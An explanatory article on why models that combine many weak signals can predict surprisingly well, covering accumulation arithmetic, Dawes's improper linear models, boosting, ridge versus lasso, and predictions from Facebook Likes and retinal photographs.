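# Why models trained on many weak signals can predict more than their developers expect

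## Weak signals, model capacity and what counts as a surprise

A predictive model is a formula, often a very large one, that turns measurements into an estimate of something unknown, such as the chance that a patient will be readmitted to hospital, next month's return on a share, or the next word of a sentence. Machine learning sets the numbers in such a formula automatically from past cases, instead of relying on people to write the rules by hand. Large models have repeatedly made accurate predictions from data in which specialists saw nothing useful. In many of these cases, the accuracy seems to come from combining thousands of signals that are each nearly worthless alone. Researchers still disagree about how much of the accuracy comes from the number of signals, the size of the models, hidden order in the data, or flaws in the data that make a task easier than it looks.

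### Training and testing a model

An imaginary clinic wants to predict which patients will come back to hospital within a year. It has the records of 1,000 past patients, 100 of whom came back. Each patient is an example, and each of the 300 measurements in a patient's record, such as age, blood sodium or a missed appointment, is a feature. The simplest useful model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training compares the scores with what happened, shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes essentially the same procedure for today's general-purpose systems, where the weights are the strengths of connections between layers of simple units and there are billions or trillions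 of examples.

A model's low error on the training patients is little evidence that it will predict well for new patients, because a model with enough parameters could store the training outcomes. The clinic therefore trains on 800 patients and keeps 200 aside as held-out data. The statistician Leo Breiman worked this way as a consultant to the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s. Breiman (2001) recalled in *Statistical Modeling* that a model built on 25,000 chemical compounds and tested on another 5,000 predicted from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine, with 95% accuracy. Another project used more than 450 weather variables to forecast ozone in Los Angeles, with five years of data for training and two for testing. It failed because it produced too many false alarms. Having hundreds of features does not guarantee accurate predictions, and only the test on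 unused cases could show which project had worked.

Five of the clinic's held-out patients are enough to show how the grading works.

| Patient | Age | Missed an appointment | Model's score | Came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | yes | 0.31 | yes |
| B | 45 | no | 0.08 | no |
| C | 66 | no | 0.12 | yes |
| D | 58 | yes | 0.17 | no |
| E | 80 | no | 0.10 | no |

Models like this are usually graded by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Patients A and C came back and B, D and E did not, which makes six pairs of a patient who returned and one who did not. The model orders every pair correctly except C and D, so its AUC is five out of six, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Accuracy would be misleading here because a model that predicted "will not come back" for everyone would be correct for about 90% of the clinic's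 patients but have an AUC of 0.5.

Now suppose that 55% of the patients who come back had missed an appointment, compared with 50% of the others. This is a weak signal: used alone, it has an AUC of 0.525, barely better than guessing. It is also nearly impossible to detect, because only 80 of the 800 training patients came back. With so few, even a feature unrelated to readmission will differ between the two groups by chance. If half of all patients have the feature, the standard deviation of that difference is about six percentage points, so a real difference of five points is hard to distinguish from chance. Among 300 such unrelated features, around fourteen would show a gap of more than twelve points.

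A model that gives weight to such accidents is overfitting, which means it fits peculiarities of the training examples and becomes less accurate on new ones. The danger grows with capacity, the range of patterns that a model can fit. If the clinic adds a weight for every pair of features, the model gains 44,850 parameters and could probably match all 800 training outcomes exactly, even if somebody had shuffled them among the patients. The number of parameters is often used to measure capacity, but it is only a rough guide. Alicia Curth, who studies statistics at Cambridge, objected in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) that extra parameters sometimes make a model more complex and sometimes less.

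The standard defence against overfitting is regularisation, any pressure in training towards simpler or smaller solutions. Ridge regression, for instance, adds the sum of the squared weights to the error that training minimises, which shrinks all the weights towards zero but removes none. Regularisation can also penalise some weights more than others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) fitted curves to points using powers of a single feature, from x to x¹⁵, with a penalty that rose steeply with the power. Training therefore used the high powers only where they were needed to fit the points. Across 100 repeated fits on three problems, the penalised curve did as well as or better than both a curve that stopped at x² and an unpenalised one that went up to x¹⁵, whatever the amount of data.

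### Weak features and weak examples

The phrase "many weak data points" has two meanings, and arguments about surprising predictions often switch between them. In the clinic, the features are weak, because most of the 300 facts about one patient are poor predictors. Breiman described this situation when he proposed adding thousands of features, each holding perhaps a small amount of information, instead of cutting the list down as textbooks advised.

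In a language model's training, the weak signals are the individual examples. Developers train the model on an enormous number of text passages, and hardly any single passage affects the result. *VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) came close to testing this directly. The team trained a model of one billion parameters under differential privacy, a method that caps what each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) can contribute to a training step and then adds random noise. This guarantees that blanking out any one passage changes the probability of any training result by a factor of about seven at most, apart from a negligible remainder. The finished model roughly matched GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. It scored 52% against GPT-2's 51% on a set of easy science questions, but only 39% against 48% on a test of completing everyday descriptions. When the team prompted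 it with the openings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorised continuations.

So a model can learn a good deal of language and common knowledge even when training limits the influence of each example. VaultGemma did worse on isolated facts, scoring 11% on trivia questions, against 40% for Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without that limit. The comparison is loose because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, but a gap like this is expected if a trivia answer appears in a handful of passages and a grammatical pattern appears in millions.

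Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar split by working back from models' answers to their training data. For two models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of particular answers. For factual questions, the answer itself appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger one's. For simple arithmetic and algebra, it almost never did. Single documents usually had less influence on these problems, and those that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, often because they demonstrated the procedure. The estimates come from influence functions, which are only approximate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under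 the Influence*, checked the method by retraining small models on controlled sets of text, and found that the "influential" examples are relevant on average but do not always contain the property in question. The broad contrast between facts and procedures is therefore more reliable than the ranking of any one document.

### Three kinds of surprise

Whether a result is surprising depends on what the developers knew beforehand, and there are at least three things they may not have known.

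Developers may not have known that the data contained the information. The discovery that a photograph of the retina reveals a person's sex was a surprise of this sort. To expect it, a developer would have needed to know that the outcome leaves some trace in the features, which depends on physiology (or, in the clinic, on hospital routine) and has little to do with machine learning. Faint traces are hard even for experts to anticipate. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, observed that large, rich datasets often contain relationships that are hard to hypothesise, especially where existing theories leave out things that have only recently become measurable. An expert who went through the clinic's features one at a time would also have found mostly noise, for the reason given above, so the fact that nobody had noticed a signal was only weak evidence that there was none.

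The phrase "the information was there" is ambiguous. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the amount of structure in a dataset depends on the computing power of whoever examines it. Their clearest case is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number into a long string of digits. The secret number completely determines the string, but if the generator is good, no observer without that number can predict the next digit noticeably better than by guessing in any realistic amount of computing time. Data can therefore contain a pattern that a small model cannot extract but a larger one can.

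In other cases developers knew that the information was there but were surprised that a very large model could extract it without overfitting. In the classical account, error on new cases falls as a model grows, then rises once the model is large enough to fit accidental patterns in its training data. Since 2018 researchers have documented models whose error falls again as they grow further, which they call double descent. Countless functions can fit the training data equally well, and to expect this second fall a developer would have had to know which one training would produce. That depends on the model's inductive bias, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) defines as the assumptions that determine how a model gets from data to a function. Many of these assumptions are implicit in choices such as width, depth and regularisation. The same work also describes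 models that fit their training data perfectly but predict badly everywhere else, so a very large model can still overfit.

Wilson denies that there was ever much of a mystery. Decades-old theory limits a model's error on new cases to its training error plus a term that grows with the length of the fitted model's shortest description and shrinks as examples are added. This limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a huge model that compresses well can still be guaranteed a low error if it also fits its training data well. The theory explains why large models need not overfit, but it is less helpful for predicting what they will turn out to do. Mikhail Belkin, one of the discoverers of double descent, told MIT Technology Review that his group's theory had seemed to cover the basics, but that "we understand nothing at all" now that models can use 100 languages.

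A general model can also surprise its developers by gaining an ability nobody trained it for. Researchers call such an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a recent example of an untrained skill. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company did not train the model on security tasks, and its skill at them arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. To foresee this, a developer would have had to know which other skills the trained ones combine to form, and how good the trained ones must be before the combination works. Past trends suggested that models would get better at security tasks, but not by how much. The UK's AI Security Institute judged the model a step up from its predecessors, in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

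### Accurate predictions that nobody can explain

Shmueli distinguishes explanatory modelling, which tests a theory about causes, from predictive modelling, which uses the same statistical tools to estimate new observations and needs only an association. For example, missed appointments may predict hospital readmission because patients who live far away both miss appointments and get treatment late. A clinic can use missed appointments as a predictor without knowing this, but it would be wrong to conclude that sending reminders will keep people out of hospital.

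The two aims can even call for different formulas. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Prediction error has three parts: noise, which no model can remove; bias, which comes from using a formula of the wrong form; and variance, which comes from estimating the formula's weights on a limited sample. Researchers who want to explain an outcome try above all to remove bias, but accurate prediction requires the smallest total error. A formula that omits a real cause can therefore predict better than the correct one if 800 patients are too few to estimate that cause's effect properly.

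Another difficulty is that many models may predict equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and generally many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables appear important. Weak signals make this worse because when hundreds of features contain overlapping information, models that rely on different groups of features can perform about equally well.

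In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, varying the strength of a ridge-type penalty and the split between training and held-out patients. Average accuracy on held-out patients was about 98%, and the most and least strongly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked genes very differently. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 splits, and for weakly penalised models in none. A biologist who read either list as a finding about cancer would partly be mistaking the effect of the penalty for biology.

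Accurate models are not always opaque, though. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that if many different models predict well, some of them are likely to be simple, and that for most noisy problems with tabular data, a model small enough to fit on an index card does about as well as a black box. In Rudin's example, predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than a plain weighted sum. This seriously challenges the view that every good prediction is due to model size, although Rudin exempts images and language, where very large networks dominate. A readable model also doesn't solve Bensmail's problem, because it shows only what that model relies on, and an equally accurate one may rely on something else.

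### Four candidate explanations

Four explanations for the surprises recur in the literature, and more than one can hold in the same case.

- Accumulation: the hints in many weak signals add up while their errors partly cancel, so that a simple count of 100 features as weak as the missed appointments would reach an AUC of about 0.76 if they were independent and the clinic knew which way each one pointed.
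- Capacity: a very flexible model can represent faint patterns and combinations of features that a smaller one cannot, and regularisation, deliberate or built into the training, keeps it from fitting accidents.
- Shared structure: as Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak (2026), in *From Garbage to Gold*, argue, many error-prone features can be traces of a few latent factors, unmeasured common causes such as a patient's general frailty, which a model can reconstruct from the traces together even though each one is unreliable.
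- Shortcuts: the model may rely on what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe as rules that do well on standard tests and fail under harder conditions, such as a form that the clinic's staff fill in only for patients who arrive by ambulance, and held-out patients from the same clinic will not expose the problem because their records contain the same form.

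## Before 2012: adding up many poor predictors

Accumulation is the oldest of the four explanations and the easiest to quantify. A few lines of algebra show why a thousand nearly worthless signals can combine into an excellent prediction, and why adding more signals can soon stop helping if they share even a small amount of error.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

A convenient measure of feature i's strength is dᵢ, the gap between its averages in the two groups divided by its standard deviation within a group. A yes-or-no feature that is true about half the time has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so the clinic's missed appointments, with a gap of five points, have a dᵢ of 0.1.

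Suppose the clinic's model gives feature i a weight of wᵢ. The average scores of the two groups then differ by the sum of all the wᵢdᵢ. If the noise in each feature is independent of the noise in the others, the variances add, and the score has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the sum of the wᵢ². The gap is largest relative to the noise when each weight is proportional to dᵢ, and it then equals

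d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

To turn this into an AUC, take one patient from each group and subtract one score from the other. The difference averages d, but its standard deviation is √2 because both scores contain noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the returning patient has the higher score with probability

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. For n equally strong features, d is simply √n times dᵢ: the gap grows in proportion to n, but the noise grows only with its square root.

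Real features are rarely independent. Suppose that the noise in every pair of features has a small correlation ρ, and that all the features shift in the same direction between the groups. The sum of n features still has a gap of n·dᵢ, but its variance is now n + n(n−1)ρ, because each pair contributes some shared noise. Dividing the squared gap by this variance gives

d² = n·dᵢ² / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

As n grows, d² approaches a limit of dᵢ²/ρ. For features with a dᵢ of 0.1, the table compares independent noise with noise that has a correlation of only 0.01.

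| Features | AUC, independent noise | AUC, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the ceiling would be 0.59. For example, a patient who exaggerates every symptom on a questionnaire raises all the answers together, and adding more questions does not remove the exaggeration.

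This makes it hard to forecast how well many weak features will predict together. With 800 patients, the measured correlation between two unrelated features is typically a few hundredths away from zero by chance, so nobody could tell from any one pair whether the true value was 0 or 0.01. Yet a model with 1,000 features would be nearly perfect if the true correlations were 0 and mediocre if they were 0.01.

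The ceiling also depends on the directions of the shifts. If half the features are higher in returning patients and half are lower, while their noise still rises and falls together, the model can subtract one group from the other. The shared noise then cancels, and 1,000 features reach 0.99 again. Correlation between features can even help when it comes from a cause they share with the outcome.

### Juries and equal weights

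The Marquis de Condorcet published a version of this argument in 1785, about votes instead of measurements. If each member of a jury has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members' errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the jury, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each juror is right 51% of the time, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 58% of the time, a majority of 1,001 about 74%, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. If jurors are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

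Psychologists later found that crude sums of this sort could compete with experts. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, called a weighted sum "improper" if its weights were chosen by any method other than finding the best fit to data, such as intuition, random choice, or giving every predictor the same weight. Dawes put all the predictors on a common scale, used common sense to choose the sign of each, and compared their equal-weight sum with human judges and with ordinary regression, which fits the weights to past cases. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

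| Prediction | People | Predictors | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 (two panels) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, although the Oregon judges' figure comes from only 23 students. Equal weights also beat regression for both groups of students. Regression did better for the psychiatric patients, where there were about 78 people per predictor, compared with nine in Illinois. This fits Dawes's rule of thumb, taken from earlier simulations, that fitted weights start to beat equal ones at around 15 or 20 cases per predictor. By that rule, the clinic would need at least 4,500 patients for its 300 features.

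Equal weights can do this well because the exact weights matter little. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Even random weights with the right signs did better on average than the judges in all three groups.

The best-known example in the article has only two predictors. Researchers asked couples to record how often they made love and how often they argued. Among 27 people at Oregon, neither count alone had a statistically significant relationship with how happy they said they were, but the frequency of lovemaking minus the frequency of arguments had a correlation of 0.40 with their reported happiness. The sample is tiny, but two other groups replicated the result. One of them found a correlation of 0.81, perhaps because its subjects rated their happiness only after counting.

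### Boosting

Dawes's method needs a person to supply the predictors. In the late 1980s, computer scientists asked whether a machine could produce its own poor predictors and combine them into a good one. A weak learning algorithm produces rules that are right slightly more often than a coin toss, whatever mixture of examples it trains on. A strong one can make the error as small as anyone likes. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant posed the question formally by asking whether the existence of a weak learning algorithm for a problem guarantees that a strong one also exists.

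Running the weak algorithm many times and taking a majority vote does not work, because the rules may all make the same mistakes. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that a weak algorithm can still be turned into an accurate one by changing the examples between runs. The algorithm learns a first rule from ordinary examples. It learns a second from a mixture in which the first rule is right exactly half the time, so the second cannot beat chance by repeating the first. It learns a third from examples on which the first two disagree, and the final prediction is the majority vote of all three.

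If each rule has an error of a on its own mixture, the vote has an error of at most 3a² − 2a³. Three independent jurors would have this same error under Condorcet's assumptions, so the reshuffling works as well as independence would. Starting from 45%, one round lowers the error to at most 42.5%. Schapire's procedure then repeats the process with combined rules in place of the original ones. After seven rounds, with up to 2,187 weak rules, the error is below 2%.

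The practical version is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, set out the steps for a yes-or-no prediction:

1. Give all the training examples equal weight, with the weights adding up to one.
2. Train a weak model on the weighted examples. Its error, ε, is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
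3. Give the model a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). A model that only guesses gets no vote, and more accurate models get larger ones.
4. Multiply the weight of every example the model got wrong by e^α and of every other example by e^−α, then rescale the weights so that they again add up to one.
5. Return to step 2 for as many rounds as desired, and classify new cases by the weighted vote of all the models.

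For a model with an error of 45%, α is about 0.1, so the weight of each misclassified example rises by about 11% and the weight of each of the others falls by about 10%. If each model is more accurate than a coin toss by γ, the combined vote's error on the training examples after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T). With γ at 0.05, this limit is below 0.7% after a thousand rounds.

The guarantee holds only if the weak model beats chance on every reweighting of the data, including those that concentrate on the hardest examples. Schapire's proof assumes that a fixed rule determines every correct answer. Hospital readmission doesn't fit this assumption, because two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and no reweighting can make the records predict which one will be readmitted. Freund and Schapire warned that boosting can fail when data are scarce or the weak models are too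 weak, and that it seems especially sensitive to noise.

Boosting also produced an early puzzle about large models. The original theory suggested that the combined vote would overfit as the number of rounds grew. It sometimes did, but in several experiments the error on held-out data kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. Schapire and colleagues explained this through margins, the size of the majority by which the vote gets each example right. Further rounds widened the majorities, and the limit on held-out error that they derived from margins does not depend on the number of rounds. Researchers returned to the same puzzle on a much larger scale after 2018, with neural networks that had more parameters than training examples.

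### The cost of learning the weights

The accumulation formula assumes the right weights are known in advance. When a model has to estimate them from training examples, each weight has some random error, and with hundreds of weak features these errors add up too.

The clinic example gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost when a model has to estimate its weights from limited data. If all 300 features were independent and as weak as the missed appointments, a model with perfect weights would reach an AUC of 0.89. If the model instead weights each feature by the observed gap between the 80 returning patients and the 720 others in the training data, many of the weights will be badly wrong and some will have the wrong sign, because chance typically moves each gap by more than its true size. The AUC on new patients is still about 0.79, because the errors in the weights are independent and largely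 cancel.

A careful analyst might instead keep only the features with an observed gap of more than twelve points, the usual standard for statistical significance. Fewer than 40 of the 300 would pass, and almost all of those would have the right sign, but a model built from them would have an AUC of only about 0.66. The rule would discard more than 250 useful features because nobody could be sure of any one of them.

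The lasso, a popular form of regression, makes a similar selection automatically. It adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the error that training minimises, and this sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises squared weights, and the square of a tiny weight is negligible, so it rarely removes a feature. The lasso's penalty is proportional to a weight's size, so a feature stays in the model only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds.

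Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, worked out what this means in a harder case than the clinic's, where even all the features together explain little of the outcome. They call signals weak when, as the data grow, no method can improve by a meaningful percentage on ignoring every feature and predicting zero. The remaining differences between methods are small, but they are not all in the same direction. With the other constants set to one, the error of ridge regression minus that of the zero prediction is proportional to

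1/λ² − 2/λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty, scaled to the strength of the signal. The first term is the noise that the weights absorb, and the second is the signal they capture. Below λ = ½, the noise dominates and ridge is worse than predicting nothing. Above it, ridge always wins, and λ = 1 is best. The analyst does not need to know the signal's strength, because the usual method of trying several penalties on parts of the training data finds the right one. For the lasso, Shen and Xiu proved that no penalty beats the zero prediction. At best, the penalty becomes so large that it removes every feature.

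When signals are weak, ridge can predict better than the lasso even if most of the features are irrelevant, which is where the lasso was supposed to be better. One set of simulations used 500 examples and 300 features, about a fifth of which were relevant. When the features together explained 5% of the variation, ridge usually beat always predicting zero, while the lasso had exactly the same error as predicting zero in 360 of 1,000 runs and often did worse. When the features explained 50%, both methods worked and the lasso was more accurate. So which method did better depended more on the strength of the signals than on how many features were relevant.

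With as many independent features as examples, the share of variation that ridge regression explains in new data is roughly the square of the share that perfect weights would explain. If perfect weights would explain 5%, ridge explains only about 0.25%. Ridge is also limited when the signal is strong. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) shows that when features outnumber examples, the share that the best ridge regression explains approaches the ratio of examples to features as the signal becomes very strong. With twice as many features as examples, that limit is one half.

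Shen and Xiu then tested the methods on six economic datasets. The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced squared error on held-out data, compared with a simple baseline. A negative number means the method did worse than the baseline.

| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market return, yearly | 16 | 0.80 | −12.19 |
| Returns on individual shares, monthly | 920 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
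| US industrial production, monthly growth | 119 | 3.49 | 3.69 |
| Economic growth of 90 countries | about 60 | 6.58 | −14.58 |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 0.48 | −1.01 |
| Court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 1.89 | −3.43 |

Ridge was more accurate than the lasso in five of the six cases. Chicago Booth's *Turning Weak Signals into Strong Predictions*, a summary for general readers, describes ridge as consistently more accurate where weak signals dominate. That is slightly overstated, because ridge was not ahead on industrial production. Some of the other margins are also fragile. For example, a few extreme splits of the data cause most of the lasso's failure on economic growth, and without them its score is −0.56. Regression with no explicit penalty was far worse than either method. On the murder data, its squared error was more than 130 times the baseline's.

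An improvement of 0.19% is useful because it applies to thousands of shares every month. A simulated strategy bought the tenth of shares with the highest ridge forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. Its Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, was 1.64 over 35 years. A small neural network with a ridge-type penalty explained 0.26%, and the same strategy using its forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 2.13.

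Although boosting was designed to combine weak rules, boosted decision trees did worse on all six datasets than random forests, which average many independently trained trees. In the simulations with weak signals, the forests used all 300 features on average, while the boosted trees used only about 28. Shen and Xiu suspect that boosting resembles the lasso in using few features, since each round selects whatever predicts best at that point. A weak rule in Schapire's sense must beat chance however the examples are weighted, and a feature that explains a thousandth of the variation in a small, noisy sample may not provide such a rule.

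### When each new feature helps more than the last

Schaefer (2025), in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?*, found that adding features to a dataset can bring increasing returns. Economists usually expect extra data to bring diminishing returns, and this pattern is well established for extra examples. In Schaefer's model, all the variables follow a normal distribution and the correlation between each pair is drawn at random. If these correlations average zero, each added feature reduces the expected error by more than the one before, until little error remains.

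A new feature contains some information about the outcome and much unrelated variation. The features already in the model predict part of that unrelated variation, so the model can subtract it. With more features, the model can subtract more, so later features can improve the prediction more than earlier ones. If the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.1, Schaefer's formula implies that the first ten features explain about 11% of the variation in the outcome and the next ten explain about another 15%.

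When the correlations average well above zero, new features at first repeat information the model already has, and returns diminish. In Schaefer's simulations, returns rise again once the model has accounted for this overlap, provided that the correlations differ enough from one pair of features to another. If the correlations are nearly identical, returns diminish throughout, as they do under the correlation ceiling. A developer who had tested only the first few dozen features could therefore see returns diminishing and wrongly conclude that more features would not help.

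The theory assumes unlimited examples, so it leaves out the error that comes from learning the weights from limited data. Schaefer's test on real data includes that error. Schaefer trained a recommendation system on a growing number of films, using a million ratings from about 6,000 people. At 2,000 films, the most the data allowed, the error on held-out ratings was still falling at an increasing rate. But the number of ratings grew with the number of films, and Schaefer could argue only that this was unlikely to explain the whole result. The films were also not added in order of usefulness, so a company that collected its most informative features first could still see diminishing returns from the start.

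### Features that people had chosen

Nearly all of this work starts from features that somebody had a reason to record. Dawes repeated an earlier conclusion that success depends on choosing the right variables and then simply adding them up. The forum post *The robust beauty of improper linear models* likewise credits the experts who choose the variables and their signs. Useless variables add noise even though their random contributions cancel out on average, which a commenter on the post had given as a reason they would do no harm. Adding 900 useless features to 100 useful ones, all with equal weights, lowers the AUC in the earlier example from 0.76 to 0.59.

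The economic datasets are less selective, since some of the 284 predictors of murder rates are combinations and powers of other variables, but economists still chose those variables. Adding up many predictors explains how a model can get more out of such a list than the people who compiled it could, but it does not explain how a model could do without the list. A pixel in a medical image has no fixed relationship with a diagnosis, because a slight movement of the patient changes what the pixel shows. A model therefore cannot just give each pixel a sign and a weight, as it can with a test score.

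In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded a set of features in each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. The regression combined the doctors' observations better than the doctors did, but it still needed an expert to examine each biopsy and turn it into numbers.

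## From 2013: traits found in Likes, retinas and X-rays

In the work described so far, people chose features that seemed relevant. Facebook's Like button, introduced in 2009, produced a large dataset that nobody had designed for prediction. A user's Likes are just the bands, brands, films and jokes they have clicked on. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used these lists to predict traits that many people keep private.

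### What Facebook Likes give away

The data came from 58,466 American volunteers who shared their profiles and Likes. Many also took psychological tests. Together they had liked 55,814 different things, but half the volunteers had 68 Likes or fewer, so a table with a row for each person and a column for each thing liked is almost all zeros.

The researchers first compressed this table with singular value decomposition, which finds groups of columns that tend to go together. This gave each person 100 scores instead of 55,814 entries. One score might be high, for example, for people who like many country singers and pickup trucks. The researchers then used an ordinary regression to predict each trait from the 100 scores, or from 30 for traits they knew for only a few hundred people. They trained the regression on nine tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until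 every volunteer had been in the test group once.

| Trait | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| African American or white | AUC 0.95 |
| Male or female | AUC 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, men | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC 0.85 |
| Gay or straight, women | AUC 0.75 |
| Parents separated before the user was 21 | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | correlation 0.75 |
| Openness to experience | correlation 0.43 |
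| Intelligence test score | correlation 0.39 |
| Satisfaction with life | correlation 0.17 |

Only 4.3% of the men had profiles stating an interest only in men, so a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be unreliable at picking out gay men. If the scores follow normal distributions and somebody picked the 4.3% of men with the highest scores, about 60% of them would be straight.

A single Like is usually weak evidence of a trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model had to rely on popular but only mildly informative Likes, such as Britney Spears. Some of the most predictive Likes have no obvious connection with the trait, such as "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. For 500 users with at least 300 Likes each, the researchers varied how many Likes the model could use. One random Like gave predictions somewhat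 better than guessing, and accuracy kept rising as they added more, but each new Like helped less than the one before. The accumulation formula predicts these diminishing gains for features that overlap.

Accumulation and shared structure explain this case well. The compression step works only because a few tastes and social backgrounds influence thousands of Likes. Capacity explains much less, since the final model is a weighted sum of 100 numbers.

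Much of the signal in Likes is probably demographic, but some of it goes beyond a person's age, sex and ethnicity. People who liked Hello Kitty were more open to experience than average, but they were also slightly younger and more likely to be African American and to vote Democrat. A model could therefore predict someone's politics largely by working out their demographic group. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) tested this for income in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*. Among 2,623 Americans, Likes and status updates predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding them to a model that already included a range of socio-demographic facts explained a further 6% to 16% of the variation.

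Later reviews have found that personality can be predicted moderately well. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* describes two such reviews, each covering many studies. In one, the correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. A correlation of 0.40 explains 16% of the variation between people, which may be useful to an advertiser with millions of customers but reveals little about any one of them.

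### Sex, age and smoking in a photograph of the eye

A Like means the same thing whoever gives it, but the pixel at a given position can show something different in each image. A convolutional neural network handles this by applying the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every position, so a filter that detects an edge works wherever the edge lies. Later layers apply more filters to the results to detect larger patterns, such as a fork in a blood vessel. Training sets the weights in all the filters, so nobody has to decide what to measure.

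Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained such a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They described it in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, a 2017 preprint published in a journal in 2018. The photographs came from 284,335 people, of whom 48,101 were volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 236,234 were patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. The network had 22 million parameters, more than ten times the number of photographs. To limit overfitting, the team stopped training when accuracy on a separate group of patients stopped improving, and averaged the predictions of ten networks.

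On held-out patients from both sources, the network distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. For current smoking, the AUC was 0.71. The table shows the network's average error for numeric outcomes, next to the error from guessing the average for everyone.

| Outcome | Network's error | Error from guessing the average | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
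| Age, UK Biobank | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 74% |
| Age, EyePACS | 3.42 years | 8.48 years | 82% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 36% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 32% |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 | 13% |
| HbA1c | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 9% |

HbA1c, a blood test that reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the past few months, was the hardest item on the list to predict. An eye doctor might well have expected it to be the easiest, because high blood sugar damages the retina and these patients had come to be screened for that damage. The model predicted sex almost perfectly, though nobody expected the photographs to show it. Expert intuition was a poor guide here to what a model could predict from the photographs.

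Some of these predictions may also depend on others. Blood pressure rises with age, so a network that can estimate age from the retina can partly predict blood pressure even if it detects nothing about blood pressure itself. The same applies to the network's forecast of major cardiovascular events within five years, which had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for age alone.

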